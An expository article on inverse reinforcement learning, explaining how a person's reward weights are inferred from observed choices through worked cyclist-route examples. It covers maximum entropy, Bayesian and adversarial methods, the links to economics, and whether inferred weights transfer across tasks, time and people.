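# Inferring a person's reward weights with inverse reinforcement learning, and whether the weights transfer across users

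## What reward weights are, and what it means for them to transfer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The answer is usually a set of reward weights, numbers that express how much the person seems to care about each of several competing aims. For example, a cyclist might have two routes to work, a road over a hill that takes 20 minutes and a flat road along the river that takes 23. If the cyclist mostly takes the river road, avoiding the climb is apparently worth at least three minutes to them. IRL turns this inference into a calculation and extends it to whole street networks, long lists of aims, and choices whose consequences arrive much later.

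*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a very large-scale version of the cyclist's problem, in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The travellers traded off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the inferred preferences improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. That model describes travellers as a group. It is a separate question whether weights inferred from one person's behaviour also describe that person elsewhere or later, or describe anyone else.

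### The cyclist as a decision process

The standard framework is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a sequence of decisions. Its states are the situations the decision-maker can be in, such as the junction the cyclist has reached. Its actions are the options available in each state, such as turning left or riding straight on. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. Most turns lead to the next junction with certainty, but on some mornings a street with a level crossing leads to a wait at the barrier. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If tiredness from an earlier hill affects them, the state has to include tiredness.

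A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value. Discounting hardly matters over one ride to work, so the sums below leave it out, but it matters a good deal when someone is deciding whether to service a machine now or next year.

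A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for the policy with the highest value.

Most work on human behaviour builds the reward out of features, which are measured quantities that a person may care about. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual linear form, here with f for the features and w for the reward weights:

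R(s, a) = w · f(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

Suppose the cyclist scores roads on two features, minutes and climbs, with a weight of −1 per minute and −4 per climb. The hill road scores −20 − 4 = −24 and the river road scores −23, so the cyclist prefers the river road. If roadworks increased the river road's time to 25 minutes, the cyclist would prefer the hill road.

The weights −1 and −4 have meaning only relative to each other. Multiplying both by ten changes the roads' scores to −240 and −230, but the same road wins. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to counting money in dollars or in cents, and proves that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the best behaviour in any environment. It proves the same for adding a constant to the reward of every state, provided the process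 never ends. If a ride stops on arrival, a bonus for every street would favour routes with more streets. Rescaling preserves the trade-off ratio, which is one weight divided by another. The cyclist's ratio is four minutes per climb, which a neighbour could understand and dispute. A rider with weights of −2 and −8 therefore has the same tastes as this one, though comparing the raw numbers would make the two look different.

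The linear form is an assumption. It penalizes the third climb of the day as much as the first, and it gives no weight to anything missing from the feature list, such as a bakery on the river road. Inferring weights is useful when people can do a task well but cannot spell out its trade-offs. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of driving, where a driver balances many desiderata but would struggle to state how much each matters relative to the others. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

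### Choices that are only mostly consistent

A cyclist won't always take the better road. A single exception would contradict a model that allowed only the best action, so researchers commonly assume Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely choices follow value. The cyclist's two roads differ by one point, so the formula predicts the river road on 73 per cent of mornings with β = 1, 99 per cent with β = 5, and 52 per cent with β = 0.1. The formula also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. If the river road took 50 minutes, a rider with β = 1 would practically never choose it.

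β multiplies the value, which is computed from the weights, so multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every predicted probability unchanged. This means that at most the product of β and the weights can be inferred from choices. A common convention is to set β to 1, so that the weights include its effect. Under that convention, a rider with weights of −5 and −20 has the same trade-off ratio as one with −1 and −4, and differs only in choosing more consistently. A difference in the overall size of the weights between people or occasions may therefore reflect a difference in consistency, with no difference in taste.

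### The inverse problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising. The investigator has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the physical world, including the agent's body. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its first mathematical treatment, in a Markov decision process where everything is known except the reward. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and considered both the case where the investigator knows the whole policy and the more realistic case where the investigator has a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. They also found that many reward functions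 fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that Russell had already noticed.

Russell asked for behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", but Amin and Singh point out that most of the work up to 2016 inferred rewards from a single fixed environment. Someone who has watched the cyclist only on the way to work has no direct evidence of how well the same weights would apply elsewhere.

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for inverse reinforcement learning. A scientist may want to know what reward a person or an animal is optimising, and an engineer may want a machine to learn a skill by watching an expert. For the engineer, a wrong reward that happens to produce the right behaviour is good enough. The scientist needs the reward itself, and so does anyone who wants to predict what the person will do in a new situation. AI safety research also tends to focus on the reward itself. *Cooperative Inverse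 Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the alignment of a robot with a human as a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is.

The rival approach, behavioural cloning, copies the behaviour directly. A learning algorithm takes pairs of states and actions and fits a rule that maps one to the other, without assuming that the actions serve any purpose. For the cyclist, the rule amounts to a table of which way to go at each junction. The table can be very accurate on the streets it covers, but it doesn't help on a diversion when the river path is closed for repairs, or anywhere in another city. Weights of −1 and −4 can still score each street in the new city, provided someone measures the minutes and climbs there and computes the best route again.

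According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued that rewards can be expected to carry over better than policies. Even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable because there is no simple way to revise it, while the reward still applies. If new states appear, the reward may only need to be extended. Ng and Russell added that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than the policy it gives rise to.

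A simulation by Fu and colleagues (2018), which Rawat and Rust recount, shows the contrast. An imitation method trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, but the ant failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. Another method recovered a portable reward, and the damaged ant learned a new crawling gait by practising with that reward. The result supports the argument about rewards and policies, but the ant had a fixed goal set by its programmers, and a person's goals may not be fixed.

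The argument for portable rewards rests on two assumptions. The first is that the inferred weights describe only the person's aims, not the environment in which the person was observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer rewards from city driving without separating preferences from the way city traffic moves. The car may drive well in the city but fail on country roads. The second assumption is that the person's aims stay the same when the environment changes. A cyclist who dislikes hills on the way to the office may seek them out on a Sunday. Better inference can remove the environment's influence from the weights, but if the person's aims change, it can only reveal the change.

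### The same formula in economics

Economists had been inferring preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice, for more than a decade before Ng and Russell. The founding example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studies one man, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In economist Fedor Iskhakov's simple version of the model, each bus comes into the shop once a month, and Zurcher either does ordinary maintenance or replaces the engine. Ordinary maintenance costs more as mileage grows, while replacement costs a large sum at once and resets the mileage to zero. From the mileages at which Zurcher replaced engines, Rust inferred the costs that would make those decisions sensible. The state is the mileage, the actions are to keep or replace the engine, and the costs correspond to the cyclist's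 weights.

Zurcher did not always replace engines at the same mileage, so Rust too needed an account of irregular choices. In dynamic discrete choice the irregularity comes from what the investigator cannot see. Zurcher noticed many things about each bus besides its mileage. The model gathers them into a random term ε(a) for each action, known to the decision-maker and hidden from the economist, and the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If these terms follow a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel or type 1 extreme value distribution with scale σ, and are independent of one another and over time, the probability of each action works out as

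P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. The two models also value future choices in the same way, because the hidden terms affect what a future choice is worth. A cyclist who can choose a road each morning after seeing that day's wind does better on average than one who must always take the same road. With σ = 1 and roads worth −24 and −23, the expected value at the fork is the logarithm of exp(−24) + exp(−23), about −22.7, which is slightly better than the river road alone. Rawat and Rust show that dynamic discrete choice and maximum causal entropy IRL both value future choices in this "soft" way. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues had earlier examined the two traditions together in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,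 called maximum causal entropy IRL the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

The two fields still explain the randomness differently. Economists assume the cyclist makes no mistakes and takes the hill road when something unrecorded, perhaps a gale along the river, makes it the better choice. In maximum entropy methods, the decision-maker directly prefers to mix actions. Others in machine learning treat the irregular choices as errors. These explanations can fit the original data equally well but imply different behavior in a new place. A cyclist who moves to a sheltered town should become more predictable if wind caused the irregular choices, but will probably remain unpredictable if carelessness did.

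Economists also care whether preferences transfer, because they use them to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data alone to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the car market would settle under other rates. According to these calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon emissions. Such a forecast, which economists call a counterfactual, depends on preferences staying the same while the surroundings change.

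### Four meanings of transfer

"Do the weights transfer?" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

| Kind of transfer | Source of the weights | What they have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| To a new task or new surroundings | One cyclist's rides to work | The same cyclist's routes in another city |
| To a later time | One cyclist's rides this spring | The same cyclist's routes on the same streets next spring |
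| To another person | One cyclist's rides | A neighbour's routes |
| From a population to a new person | The rides of a thousand cyclists | The routes of a newcomer with few recorded rides or none |

The literature contains each of these, often under the word "generalisation". Amin, Jiang and Singh studied transfer to new tasks in isolation, with a machine that acts for one human through a series of tasks and tries to surprise that human as rarely as possible. Arora and Doshi write of transferring a reward "to another agent", by which they mean that a learner who shares the expert's goals can adopt the expert's reward. That is sensible for a robot, which has no preferences of its own, but it gives no reason to think that one cyclist's weights predict the choices of another cyclist, who does have preferences.

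Weights that are stable over time don't necessarily transfer between people, because a rider could keep the same trade-off ratio for twenty years and share it with nobody. Weights that people share can also change, as when a whole town might grow more tolerant of hills because electric bicycles have become cheap. In practice, the effects of time are also hard to separate from those of surroundings. By next spring, a rider will be a year older and the council may have changed the roads, so a study of stability has to hold the task fixed.

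Transferring weights from a population to a new person differs from transferring them between two people because a population has a spread as well as an average. Suppose half the cyclists in a town would ride one extra minute to avoid a climb and the other half would ride seven, so the average is four. A pooled model, which uses one set of weights for everybody, would predict from that average that every rider takes the river route when it adds three minutes, and it would be wrong about half of them. The same thousand records can still be very useful for predicting a newcomer's choices if the model represents the two groups separately and uses the newcomer's first few rides to tell which group they resemble.

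### Two things called a preference distribution

That last step involves two probability distributions over weights, and writers use "preference distribution" for both. The first is the posterior over one person's weights: the range of weights still plausible for that person after seeing the data, with a probability for each. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it to IRL by combining prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions. In symbols, with D for one person's demonstrations,

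p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

where p(w) is what the investigator believed beforehand and p(D | w) is the probability of the observed choices under weights w, for instance from the Boltzmann formula. The other is the population distribution of weights, which describes how the weights vary from person to person. A posterior expresses an investigator's ignorance about somebody who may have perfectly definite tastes, and informative new data narrow it. The population distribution expresses real differences between people. More data make it better known, but if cyclists differ, it stays wide.

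Day-to-day scatter is neither of these, because a single set of weights can produce it. With β = 1, the choice formula turns the rider's one set of weights into a 27 per cent chance of taking the hill each morning, so a second set isn't needed to explain the mornings when the rider takes it.

An investigator can connect the two distributions by using the population distribution as the prior, p(w), for a new person. In the divided town, where everyone has a weight of −1 per minute and β = 1, a newcomer about whom nothing is known is equally likely to have a trade-off ratio of one minute or seven. On the first morning the newcomer takes the river road, which is three minutes longer than the hill road. A one-minute rider would do that 12 per cent of the time and a seven-minute rider 98 per cent, so the probability that the newcomer is a seven-minute rider rises from 50 to 89 per cent. A second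 morning on the river road raises it to about 99 per cent, while the population distribution remains half and half.

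## How the weights are computed from observed behaviour

Deciding whether a newcomer's trade-off ratio was one minute or seven required comparing only two candidate riders. Usually the investigator has no such shortlist and has to search all possible weights. Most methods do this in a loop. They guess the weights, predict how a person with those weights would behave, compare the prediction with the demonstrations, and adjust the guess. Methods differ in their criteria for a good match and in their output, which may be one set of weights, a range of plausible weights, or a reward function with no separate weights.

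### Three routes and two weights

Suppose a cyclist can take three routes to the office and has weights of −0.5 per minute and −0.8 per climb. With the rationality parameter set to 1, the Boltzmann formula turns the routes' scores into the following shares.

| Route | Minutes | Climbs | Score | Share of mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | −7.4 | 49% |
| B | 14 | 1 | −7.8 | 33% |
| C | 12 | 3 | −8.4 | 18% |

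An investigator who sees only the minutes, the climbs and the shares can work backwards to the weights. Each share is the exponential of a score divided by the same sum, so the sum cancels when one share is divided by another. The logarithm of the ratio is then the difference between the two scores. Routes A and C have the same number of climbs, so their ratio depends on minutes alone:

ln(49/18) ≈ 1.0 = w_min × (10 − 12), so w_min ≈ −0.5

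Routes A and B differ in both features, but the minute weight is no longer unknown:

ln(49/33) ≈ 0.4 = w_min × (10 − 14) + w_climb × (3 − 1) = 2 + 2 w_climb, so w_climb ≈ −0.8

Dividing one weight by the other gives a trade-off ratio of 1.6 minutes per climb. This calculation is short because the investigator has a complete list of routes and an accurate share for each. Real records tend to contain a few dozen trips, many to different destinations, through a network with too many routes to list.

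### Matching the demonstrator's features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a method that takes as input the demonstrations, a list of features, a model of the environment and a program that finds the best policy for any given reward. The method first reduces the demonstrations to feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature, instead of estimating shares. If the cyclist took routes A, B and C on 49, 33 and 18 of 100 mornings, the averages are 11.68 minutes and 2.34 climbs. When the reward is linear, the value of a policy is the sum of its feature expectations, each multiplied by the reward's weight for that feature, so two policies with the same averages are equally good for the cyclist, whatever the weights are.

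The search for a policy with the right averages goes as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

A simpler version of step 2 sets the new weights to the demonstrator's averages minus the averages of the closest mixture of policies found so far. A rider follows a mixture by picking one policy at random at the start of the journey and keeping to it.

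Suppose the search for the cyclist's policy begins with "always take A", which averages 10 minutes and 3 climbs. The cyclist spends 1.68 more minutes and makes 0.66 fewer climbs, so the first weights are +1.68 per minute and −0.66 per climb. Route B is best under those weights. The closest mixture of A and B, about 60 to 40, still falls short of the cyclist's averages by 0.07 minutes and 0.14 climbs. These shortfalls become the next weights, and route C is best under them. A mixture of 49 per cent A, 33 per cent B and 18 per cent C then reproduces the averages, and the search ends. (The sums leave out the rescaling of features to between 0 and 1 that the theory requires, which does not affect the order of events.)

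The final policy copies the cyclist perfectly, but the intermediate weights describe someone who enjoys long rides, and then someone who also enjoys hills. Route C is slower than A and just as hilly, so it is the best choice only for a rider who enjoys longer rides. A method that builds its policies from strictly optimal ones must include a policy for such a rider to account for the 18 mornings on C.

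Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learned policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own unknown reward, but they acknowledge that the method may not recover that reward. The number of demonstrations needed for this guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In their driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and a person then inspected the learned policies and chose one for each style. The weights behind the chosen policies mostly made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 in the "nice" style and +0.234 in the "nasty" style, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. But the nice driver was also supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, and the weights for those lanes were nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

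Different patterns of behaviour can also have the same feature averages. If the town had a fourth route with 12 minutes and 2 climbs, a rider who always took it would have the same averages as a rider who split the mornings evenly between A and B. Feature matching gives no reason to predict one pattern over the other.

### The maximum entropy likelihood and its gradient

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) kept the requirement that the averages match and chose, from the probability distributions over paths that meet it, the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), where ζ is a path. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so the chosen distribution favours one path over another only as much as matching the averages requires.

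The exponential formula follows from this rule. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a path and f̃ the demonstrator's averages. The standard way to maximise entropy under constraints is to give each constraint a multiplier and look for the highest point of

−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + w · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives ln P(ζ) = w · f(ζ) + a constant, and therefore

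P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(ζ′)) over all possible paths ζ′

The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. The formula applies Boltzmann-rational choice to whole paths instead of single actions.

To find the weights, the investigator maximises the probability of the demonstrations. For m demonstrated paths, the average log-likelihood is

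L(w) = (1/m) Σ ln P(ζᵢ | w) = w · f̃ − ln Z(w)

The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, needs the derivative of each term. The first contributes f̃. The derivative of ln Z(w) is Σ f(ζ) exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w), which is the average of the features under the model's own path probabilities. So

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | w) f(ζ)

or observed features minus expected features. If the demonstrator has more of a feature than the current weights predict, its weight should rise, and if less, it should fall. At the maximum the two sets of averages are equal.

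If the search starts with both of the cyclist's weights at zero, the model predicts that the three routes are equally likely, with averages of 12 minutes and 2.33 climbs. The observed averages are 11.68 and 2.34, so the first adjustment makes the minute weight negative and hardly changes the climb weight, as if the cyclist didn't mind hills. With the minute weight at −0.5 and the climb weight still at 0, the model predicts route A on 67 per cent of mornings and an average of 2.82 climbs. That is about half a climb too many, so the climb weight has to fall. At weights of −0.5 and −0.8, the predicted averages match the observed ones. When actions have certain outcomes, as turns on a road network do, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. When outcomes are uncertain, the original formula is only an approximation, which assumes that chance has a limited effect on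 behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each road segment by 22 features, including road type, speed, number of lanes and the kind of turn at the end, and fitted one set of weights to all the drivers. They then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 trips not used for fitting. Its most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with 72.4 per cent for the quickest route. They could also convert each weight into seconds of driving, which made the weights easy to interpret.

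### The sum over all possible paths

Z(w) takes the most computation because it is a sum over every possible route. On a grid of streets, a destination ten blocks east and ten blocks north has 184,756 shortest routes. At twice the distance in each direction there are about 138 billion, without counting detours. The sum depends on the weights, so it has to be computed again every time they change.

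Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the paths by using the fact that paths share streets. Their algorithm makes two passes over the map. The backward pass gives the destination a value of 1. For every other junction, it takes each street leading out, multiplies the exponential of the street's reward by the value of the junction at the far end, and adds up the results. After enough repetitions, each junction's value is the total for all the paths from there to the destination. The probability of taking a street is its share of that total. The forward pass uses these probabilities to calculate the expected visits to each street from the rider's starting point. Multiplying each street's expected visits by its features and adding up the results gives the expected features in the gradient. For a Pittsburgh network of more than 300,000 road segments, the researchers still saved time by considering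 only reasonably good paths.

This approach requires a list of states, but many human movements vary continuously and don't have one. The position and speed of a shoulder and an elbow, for example, are four quantities. Dividing each into 100 steps produces 100 million states, and as Rawat and Rust explain, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

The usual remedy is to replace the sum over all paths with a sum over a sample of candidates. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) does this for motorway drivers. For each recorded stretch of driving, Huang and colleagues generated a limited number of feasible trajectories from the same starting point, such as changing lane or keeping to it at various speeds. The gradient is still the driver's features minus the average features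 of the candidates, each weighted by its probability. They justify the short list by assuming that a driver also imagines a few candidate trajectories, evaluates them and picks one. If that is right, the sum over candidates is exact, but if drivers consider options that the list leaves out, the omission will introduce some error into the fitted weights.

How the candidates are chosen can badly distort the weights. Suppose a program draws six candidates for the cyclist and gets route A four times and routes B and C once each. Adding up the six exponentials counts A four times, so the model predicts far too many mornings on A. To fit the observed shares, it must then make A less attractive, and the best-fitting weights become +0.19 per minute and −0.11 per climb, as if the cyclist enjoyed delay. Importance sampling corrects this by dividing each candidate's exponential by the probability of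 drawing that candidate. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, showed that dropping the correction, as some earlier methods had done, gives an inconsistent estimate, which need not approach the right answer as the sample grows.

Even with the correction, a sample that misses the high-scoring paths is of little use. Ideally, the investigator would draw each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, but computing the scores requires the weights they are trying to find. Finn and colleagues therefore alternated between updating the reward using the current sample and training a policy to do well under the new reward. They used that policy to generate the next sample.

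### What a Bayesian method adds

Maximum entropy returns the same weights of −0.5 and −0.8 whether the shares come from 100 mornings or 10,000, and it doesn't indicate how far wrong they might be. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) instead estimates the posterior over one person's weights. Its inputs are the demonstrations, the transition function, a value for the rationality parameter and a prior. The method multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of the observed actions, computing each action's value on the assumption that the person acts optimally afterwards. The paper infers a separate reward for every state, but the same calculation works for weights on features. The prior can express an expectation, such as that most states have rewards near zero, or that a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low ones.

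No formula gives the shape of this posterior directly, so the method explores it with a random walk called PolicyWalk.

1. Start from a random reward function and compute the best policy for it.
2. Propose a small change to the reward.
3. Compare the posterior probability of the new reward with that of the old one. Move if it is higher; if it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
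4. Repeat many times. The rewards visited along the way form a sample from the posterior.

Step 3 uses only ratios of posterior values, so the normalising constant never has to be computed. But each proposal requires finding the best policy for a new reward. PolicyWalk keeps this computation manageable by reusing the previous policy and updating it only when the new reward makes some other action better.

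With the cyclist's 100 mornings and a prior that treats all weights as equally plausible, the posterior puts the minute weight between about −0.8 and −0.2 with 95 per cent probability, and the climb weight between about −1.3 and −0.3. The trade-off ratio is more certain than either weight, at roughly 1.1 to 2.1 minutes per climb, because an error in one weight usually comes with a similar error in the other. With only ten mornings, split five, three and two, there is still an 11 per cent probability that the cyclist prefers longer rides, which a single best estimate would not show.

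When very different rewards fit the same behaviour, the posterior has several peaks, and Ramachandran and Amir argue that its average represents it better than its highest peak. They also prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss across the whole posterior is the best policy for the average reward. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's original algorithm.

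A narrow posterior is reassuring only if the choice formula is right, and Ziebart and colleagues objected to the action-by-action formula. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places. At the first junction, one street leads to one route and the other soon forks into two. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action formula gives the first route a half and the other two a quarter each, and the split is different on the way back. An investigator could therefore mistake the layout of the junctions for a preference. The "soft" way of valuing future choices removes this problem on road networks, because it values a street that leads to two good options more highly than a street that leads to one. The practical difference was modest in the taxi data, where the action-based model's routes overlapped with the drivers' for 77.3 per cent of the distance,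 against 78.8 per cent for maximum entropy.

Computing time has been the larger obstacle. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that proposes action values and computes the reward they imply, which takes much less computation than solving for the best policy under each proposed reward. The sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and extends this kind of sampling to continuous states.

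### What a neural reward gives up

All the calculations so far depend on someone choosing the right features. Finn and colleagues instead had a neural network compute the reward from raw measurements, and used it to teach a robot arm tasks such as placing a dish gently in a rack. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), the source of the crawling ant example, combined a neural reward with adversarial training, in which two learning programs improve by competing with each other. The method needs demonstrations and an environment where a policy can practise, usually a simulator, but it doesn't need a formula for the transitions. It repeats four steps.

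1. The current policy π acts in the environment and produces a batch of behaviour.
2. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell this behaviour from the demonstrations. Its output is D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where f is a neural network and D is the estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrator.
3. The policy receives a reward of ln D − ln(1 − D) for each action, which works out as f − ln π.
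4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy under that reward.

Suppose the current policy takes the cyclist's routes A, B and C with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The policy takes A more often than the cyclist does, so the best possible discriminator gives A a probability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.70), or 41 per cent, of having come from the cyclist. The reward for A is then ln(0.49/0.70), about −0.36, while the rewards for B and C are +0.50 and +0.59, so the policy shifts away from A. Once the policy's shares match the cyclist's, the best possible discriminator gives every route a probability of 50 per cent, and f equals the logarithm of each route's share, which is −0.71 for A, −1.11 for B and −1.71 for C.

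The network scores route A 0.4 above B and 1.0 above C, exactly as in the table of scores. It does not divide these differences between minutes and climbs, so it gives no trade-off ratio. An investigator can add a minute to a route and see how far its reward falls, but the drop may vary from route to route. The network's predictions for new routes are also less constrained than those from the linear weights. The linear weights give the fourth route, with 12 minutes and 2 climbs, a score of −7.6. A flexible network trained only on routes with one climb or three could fit them perfectly and give a route with two climbs almost any score.

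Comparing two people is even harder when the reward is a neural network, because two networks can compute the same reward with entirely different parameters. There can also be many parameters to compare: the Google Maps model has 360 million, according to Rawat and Rust. Huang and colleagues chose a linear reward for their drivers because they wanted to express each driver's preferences explicitly, and were concerned that a network would be harder to interpret and might generalise worse.

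Repeating the fit can also give a different result, because most formulations of IRL have many local optima. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, warn that this threatens reproducibility in psychology and neuroscience, where later analyses build on the inferred rewards. They went back to a convex formulation by Ng and Russell, in which any local optimum is also a global one. On a simulated grid of 256 squares, this method took 1.65 seconds, and the best actions under the recovered reward matched the true best actions in 94 per cent of the squares.

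Fu and colleagues found a way to make a neural reward transfer better. They split the network f into a reward for the current state and a second part that estimates how promising each state is, so that the second part can account for the effects of the environment. If each action has a certain outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, the first part recovers the true reward up to a constant. A dislike of left turns, one of the features in the taxi model, depends on an action, so the guarantee doesn't cover it unless the state also records the last turn.

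### Weights that change within a movement

Some recent methods keep the readable linear weights but use fewer comparison paths, sometimes only one. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) introduced minimal-observation IRL (MO-IRL) for robot movements. MO-IRL uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so its weights are never negative and a lower total is better.

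1. Start with small weights and compute the best trajectory for them with an optimal control solver, a program that finds the cheapest movement.
2. Find the change in the weights that would make the demonstration most probable in comparison with the computed trajectories. Trajectories that are already improbable under the current weights count for less.
3. Compute the best trajectory for the changed weights. If it is closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost, accept the change. If not, try a quarter of the change, and so on for up to ten attempts.
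4. Add the new trajectory to the comparison set and return to step 2. In practice the researchers often kept only the latest trajectory.

Step 3 is essential when the demonstration is compared with only one alternative. If the demonstration has less of some penalised feature than that alternative, raising the feature's weight without limit drives the demonstration's probability towards 1, so the likelihood alone would never settle on finite weights. Checking the movement that the weights produce, together with a small penalty on large changes, prevents this. The overall size of the final weights therefore depends partly on where the procedure stops, and is not a measure of a person's consistency. In simulations where a point had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, the method needed between two and six rounds. When Mehrdad and colleagues removed components such as the acceptance step,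 it failed to recover a good cost function.

The speed makes it practical to fit many more weights. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) applied the method to people reaching from a seated position to touch a vertical bar. They divided each reach into six or eight equal stretches of time and gave each stretch its own weights on seven costs, including energy, joint acceleration and the rate of change of joint torque. Eight stretches need 56 weights, compared with seven in a conventional model. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used data from 15 people, with stretches only about two measurements long, to ask whether one set of weights that change over time could work for everyone.

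Joint acceleration dominated the fitted costs in the 2026 work, and its weights were highest near the start and end of the reach. The researchers take this as evidence that people's priorities change during the movement, from starting smoothly to stopping precisely. Another explanation is that the seven costs are incomplete. None directly measures how accurately the hand stops, so a person with a constant concern for accuracy might appear to care more about acceleration towards the end.

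## Why the same behaviour fits many sets of weights

With three routes to compare, an investigator could work out that the cyclist's weights were −0.5 per minute and −0.8 per climb. Suppose the council now closes route C. The cyclist chooses between route A, with 10 minutes and 3 climbs, and route B, with 14 minutes and 1 climb, and takes A on 60 per cent of mornings. That gives one equation for two unknown weights:

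ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4 = w_min × (10 − 14) + w_climb × (3 − 1) = −4 w_min + 2 w_climb

Weights of −0.5 on time and −0.8 on climbing still fit the observed choices. Weights of −0.1 and 0 also fit, and describe a rider who is in less of a hurry and doesn't mind climbs. Weights of 0 and +0.2 fit too, and describe a rider who likes climbs and doesn't care about time. Observing another ten thousand mornings would give a more precise estimate of the 60 per cent but couldn't tell these riders apart, because they all choose with the same probabilities.

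The two riders would choose differently on other roads. Suppose a hilly route takes 10 minutes and has 3 climbs, while a flat one takes 12 minutes. The rider with weights of −0.5 per minute and −0.8 per climb scores the hilly route at −7.4 and the flat one at −6.0, and takes the flat route about 80 per cent of the time. The rider who doesn't mind climbs scores them at −1.0 and −1.2, and takes the flat route about 45 per cent of the time.

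A fitting program returns an answer even when many sets of weights fit equally well. If a maximum entropy search starts with both weights at zero, it stops at the first weights it reaches that predict the right share, which are −0.08 per minute and +0.04 per climb. Those weights describe someone who mildly enjoys hills, but only because of where the search started. A Bayesian method shows the uncertainty, since its posterior narrows to a line of equally good weights. But along that line the posterior keeps the shape of the prior, so the average climb weight depends on what the investigator believed beforehand.

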